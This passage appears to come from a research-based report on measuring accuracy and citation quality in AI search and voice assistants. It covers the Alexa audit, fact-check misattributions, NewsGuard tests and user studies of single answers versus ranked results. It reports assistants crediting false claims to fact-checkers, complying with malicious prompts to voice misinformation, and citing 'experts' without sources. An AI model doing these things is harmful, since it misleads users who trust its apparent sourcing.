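A published score should also come with the judge's exact version, its full instructions, how much of each source it read and how many claims it failed to grade. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a change in the score since the last audit came from the product or the judge. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each product, with intervals, and stating whether the results are raw or corrected. If the judge is poor, or much better on one product than another, he advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction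 that gives the most favorable result.

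## What changes when an answer has no links or ranked results

A person or a model judge needs both a claim and a source to grade whether the source supports the claim. Someone who asks a smart speaker when the Port Ellery lighthouse opened might hear only "The lighthouse first shone in 1874". The reply is true, but the listener has no page to open and can't tell whether the software looked anything up. A search engine would have shown a county history, a tourist brochure and several other pages together.

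### Four situations that look alike

Four different things can be missing when an answer comes alone:

- *No search took place.* The model answered from its parametric memory, so it has no source to show.
- *The system used sources but didn't show them.* It may have read the county history and left out the link.
- *The answer names a source without linking to it.* "According to the county history, the lighthouse first shone in 1874" is an example.
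- *One answer replaces a ranked list.* The user gets a single reply instead of ten pages to compare. This can happen along with any of the other three, and also when the reply has links.

A grader can still judge correctness in every case, but has to find the evidence independently. The citation measures depend on why the link is missing:

| | Support | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
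| No search took place | No source to check | Undefined | Zero or undefined |
| Sources used but not shown | Only someone with the system's logs can check | Undefined | Zero or undefined |
| Source named without a link | A grader who finds the page can check | Depends on whether the rules count a named source as a citation | Depends on the same rule |

Replacing a ranked list with an AI answer affects what people do with the information they get, so researchers have to test it on users. The replacement doesn't itself affect any of these measures.

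### What missing links do to citation scores

For an answer with no links, citation precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Citation recall, as Liu and colleagues define it, divides by the number of sentences that need a source, so an answer with four such sentences and no links scores 0/4, or zero. Other graders exclude answers without links, which leaves recall undefined too.

Recall can change greatly depending on whether the grader includes answers without links. Suppose an assistant answers ten questions in four sentences each. In two answers, every sentence has a link that fully supports it, and the other eight answers have no links. Recall is 8/40, or 20%, if the grader includes all ten answers, and 100% if the grader drops the eight without links. Precision is 100% either way, because the unlinked answers add no links to count.

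*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, counts a missing URL as an attribution error. The EBU and BBC also penalized missing links, while Onweller and colleagues could check citations only in reports that included them. Both approaches are defensible, but a precision score means little without the share of answers that had links.

### Whether the system searched

A reader can't usually distinguish an answer from memory from one whose sources are hidden. Strauss and colleagues could partly do so for their 2025 answers because they had search logs. They counted a citation only if the page appeared in the log, so subtracting the answers with no logged page visits from those with no citations leaves the answers that used pages without citing any:

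| Models | Answers | No citation and no logged visit | No citation despite logged visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 2,394 | 817 (34%) | 1,381 (58%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5,272 | 1,242 (24%) | 67 (1%) |
| Perplexity's Sonar | 6,263 | 120 (2%) | 543 (9%) |

Most of Gemini's uncited answers therefore came after a search. The GPT-4o figures are less reliable. About 7% of the links in its answers led to pages missing from its logs, so OpenAI may have omitted some visits. Some of the 1,242 answers may belong in the last column, and some may have displayed a link that Strauss and colleagues didn't count.

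Suzgun and colleagues put the same questions from the BBC's US and Canada service to models with web search on and off for 14 days in February 2026. The models got 89–97% right with search and 51–61% without it. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, with wrong answers rising from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 a day. GPT-5's fell the least, by 31 percentage points.

The questions had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, then:

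score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/5

Scores of 51% and 61% would then mean that the models got about 39% and 51% of the answers from knowledge or informed inference. Many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories, and a model could rule out some options, which may explain why these shares seem surprisingly high for events after the models' training.

This experiment doesn't measure the effect of hiding links. Switching off search takes away information the model needs, so its answers change. Hiding the links afterwards leaves the answers as they were, and a model that was right 95% of the time would still be right 95% of the time. What the reader loses is a way to find the other 5%. On a news question like these, an unlinked answer could come from a system that is wrong one time in 20 or from one that is wrong nearly half the time, and the reader may have no way to tell which. (Having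 links doesn't settle the matter either, since GPT-5 gave at least one in 98% of its replies but ranked fifth of six on accuracy.)

### The Alexa audit

Researchers faced this problem before chatbots became popular. In 2019, Amazon's Alexa usually gave a single spoken reply, often without a source. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of the quality of such replies. Alexa had no interface through which software could submit questions as text, so they asked the questions aloud:

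1. They had 111 crowd workers suggest how they would ask Alexa about trending topics. From 2,160 suggestions, they chose four common phrasings: "What happened to", "What is going on with", "Can you tell me about" and "What is new with".
2. For two weeks from October 28, 2019, they took each day's 20 top trending US searches from Google and combined each topic with all four phrasings. They chose the prepositions by hand, because Alexa often failed on questions such as "What is going on Indiana?"
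3. Amazon's speech software read the questions to an Echo Plus speaker in a quiet room, in random order and a minute apart.
4. Amazon's transcription software turned the replies into text. Dambanemuya then checked whether each reply was relevant, accurate and up to date, and the two researchers discussed the grades until they agreed.

The results narrow at each stage:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage | Share of all queries |
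|---|---|---|---|
| Queries asked | 1,112 | | 100% |
| Alexa responded | 1,024 | 92.1% | 92% |
| Alexa recognized the topic | 777 | 75.9% | 70% |
| The response was relevant | 556 | 71.6% | 50% |
| The response was also accurate | 553 | 99.4% | 50% |

Alexa's accuracy was therefore 99.4% among relevant replies but about 50% among all questions, where silence, apologies and replies about the wrong thing count as failures. The first figure helps someone judge whether to believe a relevant reply, and the second helps someone decide whether to ask Alexa at all. Multiplying the four rates also gives about 50% (0.921 × 0.759 × 0.716 × 0.994 ≈ 0.50). If answers must also be up to date, the share falls to 47%.

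Even the 50% is uncertain. Alexa didn't report whether it had recognized a topic, so the researchers inferred this from whether Amazon's transcription software could identify the spoken topic or the reply repeated it. In an earlier paper on the same data, *Alexa, what is going on with the impeachment?*, they judged 70% of all 1,024 responses relevant, or about 717, compared with 556 in the later paper. The transcription test or stricter grading could explain the difference. If nearly all 717 were accurate, Alexa gave a good answer to about 64% of the queries.

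An irrelevant reply isn't always easy to notice. When the researchers asked Alexa what had happened at Popeyes, where a man had been killed in an argument over a chicken sandwich, it talked about the cartoon character Popeye. Few listeners would have been misled. But when the researchers asked what was going on with the impeachment, Alexa read out a Wikipedia passage on the history of impeachment in the United States. A listener might have concluded that there was no news, although Congress was then investigating Donald Trump.

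The audit also recorded where the information came from. No source was given in 60.4% of responses. Wikipedia supplied 18.6%, and news organizations only 1.4%, all from Reuters or The Washington Post. Another 14.6% were generic replies that Alexa couldn't find anything. Without these, about 71% of the remaining responses had no stated source. (The later paper gives these figures as shares of the 777 responses where Alexa recognized the topic, and the earlier one as shares of all 1,024. Both are unlikely to be right.)

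Nearly all of Alexa's relevant replies were accurate, but most responses didn't include a source. The researchers could confirm accuracy only by looking up each topic on Google and comparing the reply with several websites, and Alexa's users would have had to do the same. The percentages describe a product that is now obsolete, but the method of speaking the questions and reporting every stage still works.

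### When the named source contradicts the answer

Naming a source lets a listener look for it, but can also make a false answer sound more reliable. Full Fact's investigation *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) found cases of this. Asked about mpox, Alexa answered that US regulators had said there was no evidence the virus exists, and credited the Australian Associated Press (AAP) website. The AAP had published an article debunking that claim.

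Full Fact found three more false answers credited to the AAP and one to VERA Files, a fact-checker in the Philippines. Amazon said its systems had taken the statements out of context from pages that repeat false claims to debunk them. By the next day, Alexa had stopped giving those answers. In many other tests it had cited fact-checks accurately or declined to answer, so the investigation shows that Alexa can make this kind of error but not how often it does.

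These answers would pass a check of whether the source exists and is reputable. Reading the article would show that it doesn't support them, but Alexa named only the website, so the listener would have to find the page first. A ranked list of results would probably have shown the fact-check's headline, which often includes the verdict.

A spoken attribution can also omit the source's date, so listeners may not realize the information is old. Alexa replied that Apple had removed the messaging app Telegram from its App Store, crediting the website 3u.com. Full Fact suspects this came from a 2018 article that was correct when it was published.

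### Voice assistants in 2026

Newer voice assistants run on language models and can hold a conversation. Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *Risky AI*, tested three of them for NewsGuard on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news. They gave each assistant a neutral, a leading and a malicious prompt about each claim. Google's Gemini Live repeated the false claim in 14 of 60 replies, ChatGPT Voice in 13 and Amazon's Alexa+ in none.

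Most of the failures came from the malicious prompts, which asked for things like a radio segment presenting the claim as true. Gemini Live and ChatGPT Voice each received 20 of these. One complied with nine (45%) and the other with ten (50%), though the article is inconsistent about which was which. Each failed on three to five of the other 40 prompts, or about 8–13%, which is closer to the risk for someone who simply asks about a rumor.

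Alexa+ had no failures in 60 prompts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, even if the prompts are treated as independent. Refusals don't count as failures, although Blachez and colleagues report that Alexa+ often explained why the claim was false.

NewsGuard's subheading attributes the result to access to accurate news sources. Amazon has agreements with the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers, a big change from the two news sources in the 2019 audit. But Amazon also told NewsGuard that it has "comprehensive guardrails", and the test can't separate the effects of the two. The published scores also don't show whether the assistants named their sources aloud, so we can't tell whether a listener could have checked the replies.

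### Invoking an authority without giving an address

Chatbots that reply in text can also sound well sourced without showing a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real conversations dating from April 2023 to October 2025, each pairing an assistant's answer with the user's next message. In 368,644 exchanges, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Of those answers, 31.9% invoked an authority, such as research or experts, and 1.33% contained a written web address.

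The first figure is probably too high, and the second is probably too low. Software detected the mentions of authority by matching phrases, and a small manual check found that only about two-thirds of its detections were correct. Correcting for this reduces 31.9% to about 21%, although the software may also have missed some mentions.

The web addresses are a bigger problem, because saved conversations may omit links that users saw on screen. Only 0.5% of the Perplexity answers in these collections contained a web address, whereas Perplexity's models cited at least one page in 89% of their answers in the logs that Strauss and colleagues studied. The dates and interfaces differ, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless the saved records lost most of the links. The collections also include writing and coding requests, for which few people expect a source. The 1.33% therefore shouldn't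 be read as the share of factual answers that had links.

Biswas and Lin also found almost no correlation (0.03) between citing an authority and giving a web address. Lost links would weaken any correlation, but their practical advice is still sound, because a grader who counts "experts agree" as a citation rewards an assistant for sounding well sourced.

Users can ask for the missing source, and in 28.7% of the exchanges they requested evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. But a person who asks "Are you sure?" is relying on the same system for the reply. The records don't show whether anyone checked other sources. In the survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), about 75% of those who answered a question on checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online resources.

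### One answer compared with a list of results

Experiments can show whether people notice errors when they get one answer instead of a list. The clearest result comes from Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. They asked 90 people, in each of five rounds, to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. Some got a list of links from Bing, and the others got answers that GPT-3.5 wrote without links or a web search.

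The first four choices were easy for the model. For the fifth, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 often got wrong because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

| | List of links | Generated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of searches per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 92% | 95% |
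| Correct on the hard choice | 93% | 47% |

Generated answers halved the time people needed without reducing accuracy when the model was right, but nobody noticed when it was wrong. On the last choice, 27 of the 51 people with generated answers received a wrong answer. All 27 picked the wrong car, while the 24 who received a right answer all picked the right one. Nobody asked again about a suspicious measurement, and the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

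People who accept every answer are exactly as accurate as the model. On these tasks, a generated answer would therefore lead to better choices than a list of results only if the model was right more than about 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was well below that on the hard choice. Many current models with search would probably be above it on simple product facts, but users would still miss the remaining errors.

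The experiment can't show why the list worked better, because the people with generated answers lacked retrieval, links and alternatives all at once. Giving everyone the same text, but varying whether it had links and whether a ranked list appeared beside it, would separate these effects. The final version of the paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), reports that people who rated the generated answers as less reliable complained about the lack of sources. This suggests that links mattered to some participants, but it doesn't show how much.

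A visible warning can partly make up for the lack of links and ranked results. In a second experiment, 120 people used a language model, and some of them saw a measurement in red when the model assigned it a probability of 50% or less. On the hard choice, 53–58% of people with highlighting were correct, compared with 26% of those without it, mainly because more people with highlighting asked the model again. Asking again worked unusually well in this test because the researchers had given the model the right measurements for every question after the first. In ordinary use, a second answer could repeat the mistake.

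### Later comparisons

Later studies mostly find the same pattern. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarizes several. Liang and colleagues had people use Bing Chat and Bing's ordinary search on 24 tasks. People felt more successful with the chatbot and made less effort, but did no better. Kaiser and colleagues found that people choosing products with ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google, and did equally well. (*How Generative AI Is Transforming Consumer Decision Making*, from the German market research institute NIM, probably describes the same experiment, with 1,503 US participants.) Si and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's explanations than with Wikipedia passages and were about as accurate overall, but wrong explanations lowered their accuracy.

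Equal averages can therefore hide a large difference unless researchers report results for right and wrong answers separately, as Spatharioti and colleagues did.

Most people can use a chatbot and a search engine together, so Yazan and colleagues tested this combination with 199 people. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 answered six difficult questions, three of them wrongly. Its answers included working links, and a button opened a page of Google results without an AI summary. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

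Participants continued to rely on wrong answers even though a ranked list of results was one click away. Some checked everything and others checked nothing, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on anything about the answer. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited were pages the chatbot had linked to.

People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. This finding shouldn't count heavily against ranked results, because the researchers chose questions on which web pages conflict and used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the answer on many pages about deadly animals is the mosquito.

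### What the missing list takes away

Suppose someone searches for the height of the Port Ellery lighthouse, and the search engine ranks the misprinted brochure first and a register of lighthouses third. They would see that the tourist office's brochure gives 41 metres and the specialist register gives 31, so at least one must be wrong. They might also see that the register is newer. An assistant that relies on the brochure and replies "41 metres" leaves out the disagreement, the publishers and the dates, and gives the user no other sources to check.

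A common measure for ranked results gives credit for such a list:

reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first correct result

The list scores 1/3 because the register is in third place. If the assistant's answer counts as a list of one, it scores zero. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos compare Alexa to Google's "I'm Feeling Lucky" button, which takes the user straight to the first result. An auditor could make the same comparison by grading the assistant's answer against the top search result alone, then against the first ten. The difference between the two comparisons would show how much the other nine results help, provided that people read them.

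People who use search engines often don't compare the pages they find, and reading several takes time. A search engine can also list ten pages that copied the same mistake. A single answer has advantages when the sources agree and the model reports them correctly.

An answer can also supply some of the missing information itself. For example, "The tourist brochure gives 41 metres, but the 2025 lighthouse register gives 31" takes a few seconds to say, and it names both sources, dates one of them and shows that they disagree. Graders could score an unlinked answer on whether it includes such details, as long as they also check that the details are true.

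Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos suggest that voice assistants should state the source and how recent it is, or respond to follow-up questions such as "Alexa, how do you know that?" A language model's reply to that question would be another generated answer. It could name a source that supports the claim but the model never used, or one that doesn't exist. A grader should therefore treat the reply as a new claim to check.
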